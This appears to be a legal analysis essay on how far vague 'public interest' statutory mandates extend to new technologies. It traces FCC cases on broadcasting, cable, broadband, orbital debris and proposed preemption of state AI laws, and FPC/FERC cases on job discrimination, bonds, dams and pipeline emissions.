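# How far vague public-interest mandates reach when regulators face new technologies

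## Broadcasting, cable, internet and satellites under the FCC's public-interest standard

Many regulators work under statutes that tell them to serve "the public interest" or to protect "public health and safety" and say little more. When a new technology brings a danger that the legislature never mentioned, courts have to decide whether such a phrase covers it. American courts have argued about this for longest in broadcasting.

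Congress first put the words "public interest, convenience, or necessity" into communications law with the Radio Act of 1927. Under the previous statute, from 1912, the Secretary of Commerce had to license practically anyone who asked, and by 1926 stations were choosing their own frequencies and interfering with one another's signals. The 1927 Act created a Federal Radio Commission, which could grant a license only if doing so met the new standard. The drafters took the wording from railroad and utility law, which required a company to show "public convenience and necessity" before building a new line. In the Communications Act of 1934, Congress gave the same standard to a new agency, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which also regulated telephones and telegraphs. Congress did not define the phrase in either Act.

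The FCC's power over a technology depends on where it falls in the 1934 Act. Title II covers common carriers, businesses such as telephone companies that must serve all comers on reasonable terms. Title III covers radio, which includes broadcasting and satellites. Title VI, which Congress added in 1984, covers cable television. Title I sets out the Act's general purposes and its subject, interstate communication by wire and radio. The FCC's powers under Titles II, III and VI are explicit and wide, as the Congressional Research Service explained in *Stepping In* (2025). Beyond those titles the agency has only "ancillary jurisdiction", a power that the Supreme Court inferred in 1968 over services closely related to the ones the FCC regulates directly. So each new technology raised the question of which title, if any, covered it before any argument about the public interest could begin.

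### Radio networks, cable and music formats

In 1941 the FCC moved to restrict the contracts between radio networks and their affiliated stations. By the end of 1938, about half of the country's 660 commercial stations were affiliated with a national network. A typical contract barred the station from carrying any other network's programs, bound it for as long as five years, and let the network claim its airtime at a few weeks' notice. The FCC thought these contracts shut out new networks and left stations unable to serve their own towns. Because it did not license networks as such, it announced that it would refuse a license to any station that signed such a contract. It cited its licensing power, section 303(g), under which it is to "encourage the larger and more effective use of radio in the public interest", and section 303(i), which allows special rules for stations "engaged in chain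 broadcasting".

The networks replied that the public-interest test covered only whether a station would interfere with others and whether its owner could afford to run it. Justice Frankfurter rejected this argument for the majority in *NBC v. United States* (1943). He reasoned that there were more would-be broadcasters than frequencies, so the FCC had to choose among technically fit applicants, and it could only do that by asking who would serve listeners better. Congress had used loose language, he explained, because radio was new and changing fast. It would have defeated its own purpose by attempting "an itemized catalogue of the specific manifestations of the general problems" it wanted the agency to solve.

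That sentence is very strong support for extending a vague mandate to an unforeseen danger, but the holding is narrower. Section 303(i) mentioned chain broadcasting by name, the FCC acted through licenses it plainly controlled, and the harm it described was to broadcasting. When the networks argued that such a vague phrase must be an unconstitutional delegation of legislative power, Frankfurter answered that the phrase takes its meaning from the Act's purposes and context. This is an early form of the purpose-bound reading, under which a general phrase covers only what serves the aims of its own statute. The Court left that reading intact in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), when it rejected a similar challenge to the universal-service charge, which telephone companies pay to subsidize service in poor and rural areas. Justice Murphy, dissenting in *NBC*, did not object to the aims of the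 rules, but he thought the Court was giving the FCC a power over business contracts that Congress had withheld.

Cable television was a harder case because the 1934 Act did not mention it. Early cable operators used tall antennas to pick up television signals from distant cities and sent them to homes by wire. They held no broadcasting license and were not common carriers. In the late 1950s the FCC had concluded that it lacked authority over them and had asked Congress for legislation, which Congress did not pass. By 1966 the FCC had changed its mind. It feared that imported stations would take viewers from local ones and drive the weaker UHF channels it was trying to establish off the air. When the owner of a San Diego station complained that cable systems were bringing in Los Angeles signals, the FCC barred those systems from extending the service to new areas while it held hearings.

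*United States v. Southwestern Cable* (1968) upheld the order. Justice Harlan began with section 2(a), in Title I, which applies the Act to "all interstate and foreign communication by wire or radio", including cable. Congress had explicitly told the FCC to spread television service fairly across the country, and uncontrolled cable could prevent that. The agency could therefore regulate cable, but only so far as was "reasonably ancillary to the effective performance" of its broadcasting duties. Within those bounds it could make the rules that "public convenience, interest, or necessity requires". That phrase governed how the FCC could regulate cable, but its power to do so rested on its broadcasting duties. The Court gave almost no weight to the failed bills, in sharp contrast to the major questions doctrine of recent years, under which an agency needs clear authorization from Congress for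 powers of vast economic or political significance.

Four years later the FCC went further and required larger cable systems to produce their own programs. The Court also upheld this requirement, in *United States v. Midwest Video* (1972), by five votes to four and without a majority opinion. Chief Justice Burger supplied the fifth vote but wrote that the FCC's position strained "the outer limits" of its jurisdiction.

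The FCC also won deference, the weight a court gives to an agency's own judgment, when it wanted to regulate less. Listeners to classical and other niche stations had persuaded the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, that the FCC must hold a hearing before approving the sale of a station whose buyer planned to drop its distinctive format. The judges reasoned that the licensing provisions, sections 309(a) and 310(d), required a public-interest finding, and that diversity of programs was part of the public interest. In a 1976 policy statement, the FCC declined to review format changes. It thought that competition among stations would produce more variety than government review could, and that policing formats would discourage stations from trying new ones. The Supreme Court sided with the agency by seven to two in *FCC v. WNCN Listeners Guild* (1981). Justice White wrote for the majority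 that the FCC's judgment about how best to serve the public interest deserved "substantial judicial deference", even where it rested on an unprovable market forecast. He added that the agency should watch the consequences and be ready to change its policy. Justice Marshall, in dissent, objected that the policy made no provision for cases in which the market plainly failed.

*WNCN* is easy to read too broadly, because no one in the case disputed that the FCC could license radio stations, only how it used discretion that everyone agreed it had. That kind of deference gives an agency room to act within its field, but it also lets the agency decide that a danger there needs no rule at all. An advocate who wants a regulator to act on a risk that Congress never named therefore needs both a statutory phrase that covers the risk and a regulator willing to use it.

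### Where the authority ran out

The Court first set a firm limit in another cable case, *FCC v. Midwest Video* (1979). In 1976 the FCC had ordered cable systems with 3,500 or more subscribers to build at least twenty channels and to open some of them to the public, schools, local government and anyone who wanted to lease time. It argued that these rules, like the program-production rule the Court had approved in 1972, would add local outlets and variety. The Court struck them down, six to three. Justice White reasoned that the rules made cable operators common carriers, because operators had to carry whatever outsiders brought them, on a first-come basis and without control over content. Section 3(h) barred the FCC from treating broadcasters as common carriers, and since its power over cable derived from its power over broadcasting, it could not treat cable operators that way either. The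 agency had wide latitude, he wrote, but "was not delegated unrestrained authority". Congress could supply the missing power and partly did so in 1984, when it let local franchising authorities require public-access channels and itself required larger systems to lease some channels.

*Comcast v. FCC* (2010) concerned the FCC's authority over internet providers. In 2007, subscribers found that Comcast was interfering with BitTorrent and other programs that let users exchange large files directly. The FCC ruled that this violated federal internet policy and ordered Comcast to disclose its practices. It conceded that it had no express authority over an internet provider's network management, so it claimed ancillary jurisdiction through section 4(i), which lets it do what is "necessary in the execution of its functions". The D.C. Circuit required that the subject fall within Title I's general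 grant of jurisdiction, which Comcast conceded it did, and that the rule be reasonably ancillary to a responsibility Congress had actually imposed. The court held that the FCC had not met the second condition.

The FCC had relied mainly on statements of policy. Section 230(b) declares a US policy of promoting the continued development of the internet, and section 1 sets the goal of rapid and efficient communications at reasonable charges. Judge Tatel held that such statements can help to interpret a power that exists elsewhere in the Act but cannot create one. If they could, he wrote, the FCC might impose on internet providers nearly any rule that the Act allows for telephone companies, broadcasters or cable systems, which would "virtually free the Commission from its congressional tether". He also considered the FCC's other proposed sources of authority one by one, including section 706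 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which encourages the deployment of advanced networks. Section 706 did not help because the FCC's own earlier ruling that it conferred no power was still in force.

*Comcast* is probably the most useful of the FCC cases for understanding vague mandates in general. Nearly all regulatory statutes open with broad purposes, and an agency facing a new danger will naturally cite them. After *Comcast*, the agency must also name the duty that the danger would prevent it from performing.

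The FCC spent the next fifteen years trying to move broadband to a part of the Act that gave it more power. If internet access was a "telecommunications service", Title II applied, and the agency had ample power to impose net neutrality rules, which forbid blocking, slowing and paid fast lanes. It had very little power to do so if internet access was an "information service" under Title I. The classification changed with the party in the White House, in 2015, 2018 and 2024. The D.C. Circuit upheld the first two changes largely because of the *Chevron* rule, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute.

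In *Ohio Telecom Association v. FCC* (2025), the Sixth Circuit reviewed the FCC's 2024 broadband order without deferring to the agency's reading of the statute, because the Supreme Court had overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* (2024) and held that judges must find a statute's best meaning for themselves. The statute defines an information service as "the offering of a capability" for acquiring, storing, retrieving or otherwise handling information "via telecommunications". The FCC argued that websites and apps provide this capability, while the internet provider merely carries the traffic. The court answered that a provider can offer a capability for retrieving information without creating the information, and that this is what broadband subscribers buy. An earlier panel of the same court had suspended the order partly under the major questions doctrine, but the final judgment relied on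 the text instead. The public-interest phrase played almost no part, because the FCC had lost on the earlier question of which title of the Communications Act applied.

### Orbital debris

With satellites, the FCC faced a different type of danger, a physical chain reaction that could spoil parts of space for everyone. Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais, two NASA scientists, described it in 1978. If a band of altitude with volume *V* holds *N* objects, each with a collision cross-section of about σ and moving at a typical relative speed *v*, the expected number of collisions per year is roughly *N*²σ*v*/2*V*. Doubling the number of objects therefore quadruples the collisions, while air drag removes objects only in proportion to *N*. Above some density, collisions make fragments faster than drag removes them, the fragments cause further collisions, and the amount of debris keeps growing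 even if nobody launches anything again.

The severity of the debris problem depends on altitude. At 400 kilometers, the thin air clears debris within a few years, but at 800 kilometers this can take a century or more. In February 2009, a defunct Russian satellite, Cosmos 2251, struck a working American one, Iridium 33, at nearly 800 kilometers, producing roughly two thousand fragments large enough to track. A full cascade of collisions would unfold over decades, and researchers disagree about how close the most crowded orbital bands are to the threshold for one.

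The Communications Act contains no mention of debris, but in 2004 the FCC began asking every satellite applicant for a debris plan and required operators in geostationary orbit to move old satellites to a disposal orbit. In 2020 it added numerical limits. Applicants must now show, among other things, that each satellite has less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of hitting a large object during its orbital life, and that the risk of falling debris killing or injuring someone is below 1 in 10,000. In September 2022 the commissioners voted 4–0 to require operators in low orbit, below 2,000 kilometers, to dispose of a satellite within five years of the end of its mission; the older guideline had allowed twenty-five. The new limit covers satellites launched after 29 September 2024, including foreign ones whose owners want to serve the American market.

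The FCC based its authority over orbital debris on the clauses behind *NBC*. Nobody may transmit from a satellite without a Title III license, and the FCC may grant one only if that serves the public interest. The FCC argued that the license is tied to the satellite's physical operation because operators steer spacecraft by radio. It also argued that debris threatens to raise the cost of the services it licenses, make them less reliable and interrupt them. It took its purpose from section 303(g), which tells it to encourage the larger and more effective use of radio.

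The sharpest objection came from the Democratic and Republican leaders of the House Science Committee, who asked the FCC to wait days before the 2022 vote. They doubted that Congress had given it clear authority over debris, and they feared that its rule would conflict with work by other agencies with more expertise in space. The objection has some merit. A satellite's radio is usually silent after its mission ends, which is the period the five-year limit covers, so the FCC is using a license to transmit to regulate the movements of a satellite that has usually stopped transmitting. The FCC has to answer that the operator accepts disposal as a condition of receiving the license, and that debris from one licensee harms the transmissions of others. That answer seems reasonable under *NBC* and *Southwestern Cable*. After *Loper Bright*, a court would owe the FCC no deference on the meaning of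 the statute, though it might still give the agency some discretion to choose five years rather than ten.

No court appears to have decided whether the FCC's public-interest authority covers orbital debris. In *Viasat v. FCC* (2022), Viasat, a rival of SpaceX, argued that the FCC should have studied the environmental effects, including collisions, of a change to SpaceX's Starlink satellites. The D.C. Circuit held that Viasat lacked standing for this claim because the chance of a Starlink satellite hitting Viasat's own was too speculative, and it did not address the FCC's power over debris. In 2023 the satellite broadcaster DISH paid $150,000 after leaving an old satellite well short of its promised disposal orbit. This was the FCC's first debris penalty, but DISH settled, so nobody litigated the FCC's authority to impose it. The debris rules have lasted for more than two decades mainly because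 the companies they bind need licenses and mostly want usable orbits too. Their survival without challenge is some evidence that the FCC's interpretation is workable, but weaker evidence that it is correct.

### Section 253 and state AI laws

A company needs no FCC license to train an AI model, so the agency lacks the licensing power that supported its debris rules. Its interest in AI law came instead from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which directed it to evaluate whether state AI regulations interfere with its duties under the Communications Act. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, offered an explanation for this odd choice in *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?*. It said that no other federal agency has both the power to preempt (override) state law and a field even vaguely relevant to AI. The group added that the FCC had never claimed authority over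 anything to do with AI. That goes slightly too far, since the agency ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the robocall statute, though in that case it was interpreting a word Congress had put in the law.

On 30 September 2025 the FCC issued two notices. One, an inquiry into state and local obstacles to laying cable and fiber, mostly concerned permits and fees, but in paragraph 53 the agency asked whether state or local laws "seeking to govern or limit uses of AI" were effectively prohibiting wireline telecommunications service. In the other, which covered wireless networks, the FCC invited commenters to provide "legal theories" for preempting such laws under sections 253 and 332(c)(7), according to the law firm HWG's *AI & Emerging Technologies Alert* (2025).

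Congress enacted Section 253 in 1996, when it was opening local telephone markets to competition. Subsection (a) forbids any state or local requirement that prohibits, or has the effect of prohibiting, "any entity" from providing a telecommunications service. Subsection (b) preserves competitively neutral state rules that are necessary for purposes such as public safety and consumer rights. Under subsection (d), the FCC must preempt a violation "to the extent necessary" to correct it. Compared with the public-interest standard, this is a specific power with a specific object. Section 332(c)(7) is narrower still. It concerns where companies may place and build wireless facilities, and the Congressional Research Service pointed out that the FCC may not preempt beyond its terms.

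President Trump added a second task on 11 December 2025 with Executive Order 14365, which mainly opposes state AI laws through lawsuits and funding conditions. It also directs the FCC to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the deadline is ninety days after the Commerce Department publishes its evaluation of those laws. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, confirmed that the agency would open the proceeding and said it was "open-minded on where that goes", FedScoop reported.

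An AI disclosure standard would need more statutory support than the section 253 inquiry does, since the inquiry at least concerns obstacles to telephone and data lines. To require reports from AI developers, the FCC would need authority over them, and under *Comcast* that authority must be tied to a responsibility Congress imposed on the agency. A president can direct an agency to use its existing authority, but cannot expand that authority by executive order.

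The attorneys general of twenty-two states and the District of Columbia filed Arizona et al.'s *Reply Comments* (2025) six days after the order. Two of them, from Tennessee and Utah, are Republicans. Their central argument follows from the classification fights over broadband. They argued that Section 253 protects telecommunications services, while a chatbot, a ride-hailing app or a shopping site's ranking system is an information service because it generates and processes information, and the FCC has no general power to regulate information services. They then relied on *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), in which the D.C. Circuit held that where the FCC "lacks the authority to regulate, it equally lacks the power to preempt state law".

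They added that the FCC had left "artificial intelligence" undefined, and that AI is essentially software. An agency that could override state oversight of decisions made by software, they argued, would have to be ready "to regulate the entire economy, from self-driving cars to the practice of law". On that theory, they suggested, the FCC could stop a state court from disciplining a lawyer who had electronically filed a brief full of invented citations. They also invoked the major questions doctrine and the rule that Congress must be "unmistakably clear" before a federal statute upsets the usual balance between federal and state power.

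The attorneys general added that the effect must be real even where telecommunications is involved. The FCC's own test since 1997 has been whether a state requirement materially inhibits a company's ability to compete, and the Ninth Circuit held in 2008 that a mere possibility of prohibition is not enough. The FCC had identified no state AI law with any such effect. State laws on deepfakes, on rent-setting software or on telling consumers that they are talking to a machine do not affect whether anyone can run a network. Nineteen states filed similar objections in the wireless proceeding a month later, in California et al.'s *Reply Comments* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) reported that it and two other advocacy groups had also told the FCC that Congress gave it no such jurisdiction.

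Those objections come from parties defending their own interests. Lawrence Spiwak, president of the Phoenix Center, a policy institute in Washington, would like the FCC's side to win, which gives his analysis extra weight. He thinks state AI bills are multiplying into a costly patchwork and that there should be one national framework. Yet in *Can the Federal Communications Commission Preempt State AI Laws?*, he judged it "highly unlikely" that the FCC could establish one under existing law. Section 253 lets the agency remove barriers to entry into telecommunications, but AI is a general-purpose technology. Section 332(c)(3), another wireless provision, doesn't help either, because Congress itself preempted the states there and left the FCC only to rule on their requests to regulate rates again.

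The remaining provision, section 706, directs the FCC to encourage advanced networks "in a manner consistent with the public interest, convenience, and necessity", by methods that remove barriers to investment. Courts have accepted at different times that section 706 grants the FCC power and that it only exhorts. Spiwak thinks the answer makes no difference for preemption, because section 706 contains no clear statement about overriding states. He cites the long fight over city-owned broadband. In *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004), the Supreme Court held that "any entity" in section 253 did not clearly include a state's own cities, so states could forbid their cities to sell telecommunications. The FCC had taken the same view in 2001, when it rejected the cities' petitions. In 2015 it changed course and used section 706 to preempt laws in Tennessee and North Carolina that restricted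 where cities could offer broadband, but the Sixth Circuit threw out the order. The analogy with AI is imperfect, because a state's control over its cities is closer to the core of its sovereignty than its control over software companies. But the failure to find a clear statement in section 706 still applies to AI.

Spiwak also worries that if the FCC succeeded in stretching the Act far enough to reach state AI laws, a later, more interventionist commission could use the same authority to regulate AI. Judge Tatel had this kind of expansion in mind in *Comcast*.

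Internet telephony offers the FCC a better precedent. Courts have so far upheld the FCC when it preempted state telephone-style regulation of internet calls, even though the agency has never settled how to classify them. In *Charter Advanced Services v. Lange* (2018), the Eighth Circuit held that such calls were an information service and that state regulation conflicted with a federal policy of leaving information services alone. On that view, the FCC might keep states out of a field it does not itself regulate. But in 2019 Justice Thomas questioned whether a mere policy of not regulating counts as "law" that can displace a state's, and in *Mozilla* the D.C. Circuit refused to let the FCC preempt state net neutrality rules wholesale on similar grounds. The Second and Ninth Circuits have since used the same kind of reasoning to reject challenges to state broadband laws. The FCC's long effort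 to free broadband from Title II has therefore weakened its position against the states, and the judgment in *Ohio Telecom*, which the agency's present leadership welcomed as policy, weakened it further.

The trade groups that backed the inquiry asked for less than its critics feared. INCOMPAS, which represents competing network companies, called the idea "targeted in that it does not regulate AI models writ large", according to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026). It wanted the FCC to look at state laws that limit AI in network management, fraud prevention or the automation of permits. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce likewise pointed to networks that find and repair their own faults. This is the most plausible version of the argument, since a carrier would have a respectable claim under section 253(a) if a state forbade automated systems it needed to run a modern network.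 But that reasoning would apply to hardly any of the state laws in dispute, and clearly not to a statute on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

The wider industry case rests on cost and is addressed to Congress. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimated that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through tax revenue from faster adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. At a panel on 1 December 2026, the association's president, Matt Schruers, made the more concrete point that some states require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists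 Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, wanted states to keep responsibility for fraud, deepfakes and children's safety, and the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Neither man's argument bears on what Congress meant in section 253.

The FCC's next formal step mostly left AI aside. In June 2026 it followed its wireline inquiry with proposed rules, published as *Build America* (2026). The rules would presume a violation of section 253 when a state or city takes more than 120 days over an application to use public rights-of-way, and would tie fees to actual costs. No heading in the document concerns AI. The closest proposal would stop states and cities from adding requirements to telecommunications lines on the ground that the lines also carry other services. Davis Wright Tremaine's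 *FCC Proposes National Standards for Wireline Access to Rights-of-Way* (2026) gives state regulation of broadband prices as its example.

All three commissioners voted for the proposal, but Gomez (2026) doubted its legal basis even for permits. In *Statement of Commissioner Anna Gomez*, she observed that subsection (d) refers to preempting a particular "statute, regulation, or legal requirement" after finding a violation. She suggested that this reads like a power to decide cases one at a time, and asked whether blanket rules could survive as the "best" interpretation after *Loper Bright*. If she is right, the FCC could not preempt state AI laws as a category either. It would have to show, for each law, what telecommunications service that law had prohibited.

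The period for replies on the June proposal closed on 5 November 2026. At the end of that month, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) listed the year's main federal attempts to override state AI laws: the executive order, a White House legislative framework and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission. It listed no FCC rule or ruling. By then Democrats had won both houses of Congress, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) included the FCC among the subjects on which incoming lawmakers had promised oversight.

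## Electricity and gas regulators and the rule that purpose limits the phrase

Congress also gave the public-interest standard to the Federal Power Commission (FPC), and the Supreme Court's clearest statement of what the phrase excludes came from a dispute over its powers. Congress created the FPC in 1920 to license dams on federal waterways, gave it control of wholesale electricity rates in 1935 and added interstate gas in 1938. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) took over most of its work in 1977. Both the Federal Power Act and the Natural Gas Act describe their industries as "affected with a public interest" and use the term "public interest" in many of the powers they grant, but neither defines it.

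### A petition about job discrimination

In 1972 the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and several other organizations asked the FPC to ban employment discrimination at the companies it regulated. Their draft rule declared equal employment opportunity part of the public interest. It required every company to run an affirmative action program and let any worker bring a complaint to the Commission, which would have to hold hearings and issue orders. The Commission would also consider a company's record whenever the company applied for a rate change or a license, and violations would cost $500 a day. The groups argued that Congress had told the Commission to serve the public interest, and that ending job discrimination was in the public interest.

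The FPC replied that it had no jurisdiction. It said its statutes were for the economic regulation of companies that develop energy resources, and it saw no "necessary nexus" between that regulation and how those companies treated their staff.

In the D.C. Circuit's *National Association for the Advancement of Colored People v. Federal Power Commission* (1975), Judge McGowan thought both sides had overstated their case, and he separated two powers that they had conflated. He held that the Commission could not regulate discrimination for the sake of ending it, by prescribing personnel practices, hearing complaints and punishing offenders, because Congress had charged it with conserving natural resources and securing cheap and plentiful energy, not with "advancing all public interests". But it could take a company's proven discrimination into account when setting rates or granting licenses,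 because discrimination can cost money and a regulator that protects customers from overcharging has to consider who bears that cost.

McGowan listed six such costs: back pay, lost government contracts, the legal bills from either, strikes and boycotts, the higher labor costs of hiring from a smaller pool, and the inefficiency of demoralized employees. He suggested that the FPC might presume that a company with a very poor record had wasted a certain percentage of its payroll, or deny it a license. Since the FPC seemed to have disclaimed even this narrower power, the court vacated the FPC's order and sent the case back.

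Both sides then went to the Supreme Court. In *NAACP v. FPC* (1976), all eight participating justices voted to affirm. Justice Stewart, writing for seven of them, began with the Commission's duty to set "just and reasonable" rates. He agreed that it had to stop companies from charging customers for illegal, duplicative or unnecessary labor costs. He explained that a utility that gives back pay to a worker it discriminated against pays twice for work done once, so the Commission should leave the award out of the costs that customers cover.

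Stewart rejected the NAACP's argument about the phrase itself. He wrote that the words "public interest" in a regulatory statute are "not a broad license to promote the general public welfare" and that they take their meaning from the statute's purposes. He cited *NBC*, the radio-network case. The main purpose of the two energy Acts was to secure plentiful electricity and gas at reasonable prices, and the parties had found nothing in the text or history of either Act to suggest that Congress also had job discrimination in mind. As a comparison, he noted that Congress had unmistakably declared a national interest in collective bargaining, but nobody supposed that it had thereby directed the FPC to hear charges of unfair labor practices.

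Stewart wrote that ending discrimination was clearly an important national goal and that Congress clearly could have given the FPC the job, but that the only question was whether it had. Showing that a danger is serious therefore does little, on its own, to show that a regulator has power over it.

The Supreme Court was also more cautious than McGowan about which costs would count. Stewart declined to endorse the whole list and referred to costs that a court or the responsible agency had "demonstrably quantified" or could quantify. Justice Powell, concurring, thought the last three items could never meet that standard. He thought the cost of demoralized employees to a utility could only be guessed, and he did not want attempts to calculate it to prolong rate cases. Chief Justice Burger agreed only with the result. He would have let the FPC's refusal stand because Congress had centralized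 enforcement in the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and a second enforcer might issue conflicting orders.

The FCC's own employment rules posed an obvious difficulty for this reasoning, which Stewart addressed in a footnote. The FCC had to ensure that broadcasters' programs fairly reflected the tastes and viewpoints of minority groups, and its employment rules could be justified as necessary for that duty. No one had argued that the FPC needed similar rules to promote energy production at reasonable rates. The D.C. Circuit had explained more fully why the FCC might need such rules. A station that shuts minorities out of its staff will tend to neglect minority audiences, and the bias in its programs may be too subtle for a regulator to correct directly, so the FCC may have to address the discrimination in hiring that causes it. A power company that discriminated among its customers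 would be much easier to catch, and the FPC already had express authority to stop it.

In 1971 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, reminded companies to disclose civil rights proceedings that could affect their business. McGowan saw nothing unusual in this, since investors need to know about any serious lawsuit. The same social harm justified employment rules at one agency, a disclosure notice at another, and an adjustment to customers' bills at a third.

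### Bonds and salmon

The Supreme Court had twice before told the FPC to consider matters it wanted to leave out. In *Gulf States Utilities Co. v. FPC* (1973), a power company wanted to issue $30 million of bonds to pay off short-term debt. Section 204 of the Federal Power Act allowed this only if the Commission found the bonds "compatible with the public interest". Two Louisiana cities, Lafayette and Plaquemine, objected. They had agreed to pool generating capacity with Dow Chemical and a rural cooperative, and they alleged that Gulf States and two other utilities had conspired to wreck the plan. The cities said that lawsuits and lobbying had delayed the cooperative's federal loan for so long that the money, when it arrived, would pay for a power station but not for the transmission lines. They also said the bonds would help finance this campaign. The FPC called all of this irrelevant to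 a refinancing and approved the bonds without a hearing.

The Court ruled six to three against the Commission. Justice Blackmun traced the Act to the "power trusts" that dominated the industry before 1935, and held that the Commission must, as a general rule, consider whether a security would harm competition. He found support in the drafting history. An early version of section 204 had listed four permissible purposes for a security, and Congress replaced the list with the general phrase to make the section more flexible. Blackmun left the Commission considerable discretion. It did not have to hold a hearing on every objection, and it might have been right to reject this one quickly, but it had to explain why.

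Justice Powell, in a dissent that Stewart joined, objected that the FPC had treated section 204 as a protection against unsound financing for more than a third of a century, and that the agency deserved deference. The FPC could deal with anticompetitive conduct directly in cases about rates, mergers or connections between utilities. Utilities usually bring bonds to market within 45 to 90 days, and an antitrust dispute could make them miss a favorable time to sell.

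The cities had also complained to the SEC about securities that another alleged conspirator wanted to issue. The SEC had turned them down too, but in the D.C. Circuit's *City of Lafayette, Louisiana v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1971), Judge Leventhal upheld its refusal while sending the FPC's order back. The SEC controlled only the terms of the securities, whereas the FPC supervised how utilities operated and could, for example, order one to connect with another on reasonable terms. Leventhal observed that the same phrase can mean different things in different statutes. His ruling suggests that one can learn an agency's purpose from the powers Congress gave it.

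The U.S. Supreme Court's *Udall v. FPC* (1967) required the Commission to look much further ahead. The FPC had licensed a joint venture of four private power companies to build a dam at High Mountain Sheep on the Snake River. Stewart Udall, the Secretary of the Interior, argued that the federal government should build it instead. Justice Douglas sent the license back because the Commission had never properly examined that alternative, which section 7(b) of the Act required it to do, and he also asked whether any dam should be built.

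Salmon heading for the sea would have to pass through the turbines, and in August the deep water of the reservoir would hold less than three parts per million of oxygen, but salmon need about five. Douglas was also unsure that the region needed the power. Licenses ran for fifty years, and he quoted a forecast that nuclear energy might supply about a third of total consumption by 2000, which proved far too high. He held that the Commission could not judge the public interest until it had explored future supply and demand, other sources of power, the value of wild rivers, and the protection of salmon and wildlife. Justice Harlan, dissenting with Stewart, thought the majority had replaced the Commission's judgment with its own views on fish and nuclear power. The Commission's judgment rested on more than 14,000 pages of testimony and exhibits. In 1975 Congress barred new dams on that stretch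 of the river.

Douglas had considerable statutory support for his reading of the phrase in *Udall*, which looks like the most generous one. Section 10(a) required that a project suit a plan for "beneficial public uses, including recreational purposes", and fishing is a recreational purpose. Other statutes required federal agencies to protect migratory fish and wildlife. Stewart reconciled the cases in another footnote to *NAACP*, where he counted conservation, environmental and antitrust questions among the energy Acts' subsidiary purposes.

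### A three-step test

Together these decisions give a test for whether a public-interest mandate covers a particular harm, although no court has stated it in exactly this form.

1. Find out what the statute is for, from its text, the powers it grants and the problem that led Congress to pass it. Other statutes can help. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) made the environment the business of every federal agency, whereas Congress gave job discrimination mainly to the EEOC.
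2. Ask whether the harm affects one of those purposes, and trace how. Back pay affects customers' bills by a route that an accountant can follow. Low morale may affect them too, but no one can say by how much.
3. Ask whether the regulator would be weighing the harm or forbidding it. A regulator can usually weigh a relevant harm in a decision it has to make anyway. To forbid the harm outright, it must show that the ban is itself a means to the statute's purpose, as the FCC's employment rules were.

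A regulator that weighs a harm can still refuse a project because of it. Douglas plainly thought the loss of the salmon might be reason enough not to build the dam. But the FPC would have been refusing a project that needed its license, and would have gained no power to protect salmon from fishing fleets.

### Pipelines and climate change

A company that wants to build an interstate gas pipeline needs a "certificate of public convenience and necessity" from FERC. Most of the climate damage comes when someone burns the gas, often in a power plant that FERC did not license. This makes it hard to decide how far the agency has to trace the effects of its approval.

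Most of the litigation has arisen under NEPA, which requires an environmental impact statement before any major federal action that would significantly affect the environment, but does not dictate what the agency then decides. The D.C. Circuit's *Sierra Club v. FERC* (2017) concerned three connected pipelines in Alabama, Georgia and Florida, the longest nearly 500 miles. They were to carry more than a billion cubic feet of gas a day, largely for Florida's power plants. Burning that much gas releases roughly 20 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year. Judge Griffith held that FERC's impact statement contained too little information about these emissions. He relied on the Natural Gas Act as well as NEPA, reasoning that FERC needed to know how much environmental damage the pipelines would do because it could refuse them a certificate if the damage was too great.

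Judge Brown dissented on this point. Steptoe's *If a Power Plant Burns* explained that she thought FERC did not have to consider the plants' emissions because a separate agency licensed the plants. Both judges recognized that more gas would mean more emissions, but they disagreed about whether the other agency's licensing decision relieved FERC of responsibility for those emissions.

The environmental groups' victory had little practical effect. FERC estimated the emissions and reinstated the certificate in March 2018. Climate Case Chart's *Sierra Club v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* records that the estimates did not change FERC's view that the project was environmentally acceptable. An agency can meet a duty to consider a harm and still give it very little weight.

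The Supreme Court then took a much narrower view of which effects an agency must study. The Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railroads, had approved an 88-mile line to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The D.C. Circuit threw out the approval, partly because the Board had not fully studied the extra drilling at one end of the journey and the refining at the other. The justices reversed 8–0. Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025) summarizes the two grounds: courts owe agencies substantial deference in NEPA cases, and NEPA did not require the Board to consider projects separate in time and place from the railway. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision* notes that the Court also reaffirmed a 2004 decision that an agency need not analyze effects it has no authority to prevent.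 Justice Sotomayor, joined by two colleagues, would have decided the case on that ground. In her view, the Board could not lawfully reject a railway because of what oil companies would do with the oil, so it had no reason to study those effects.

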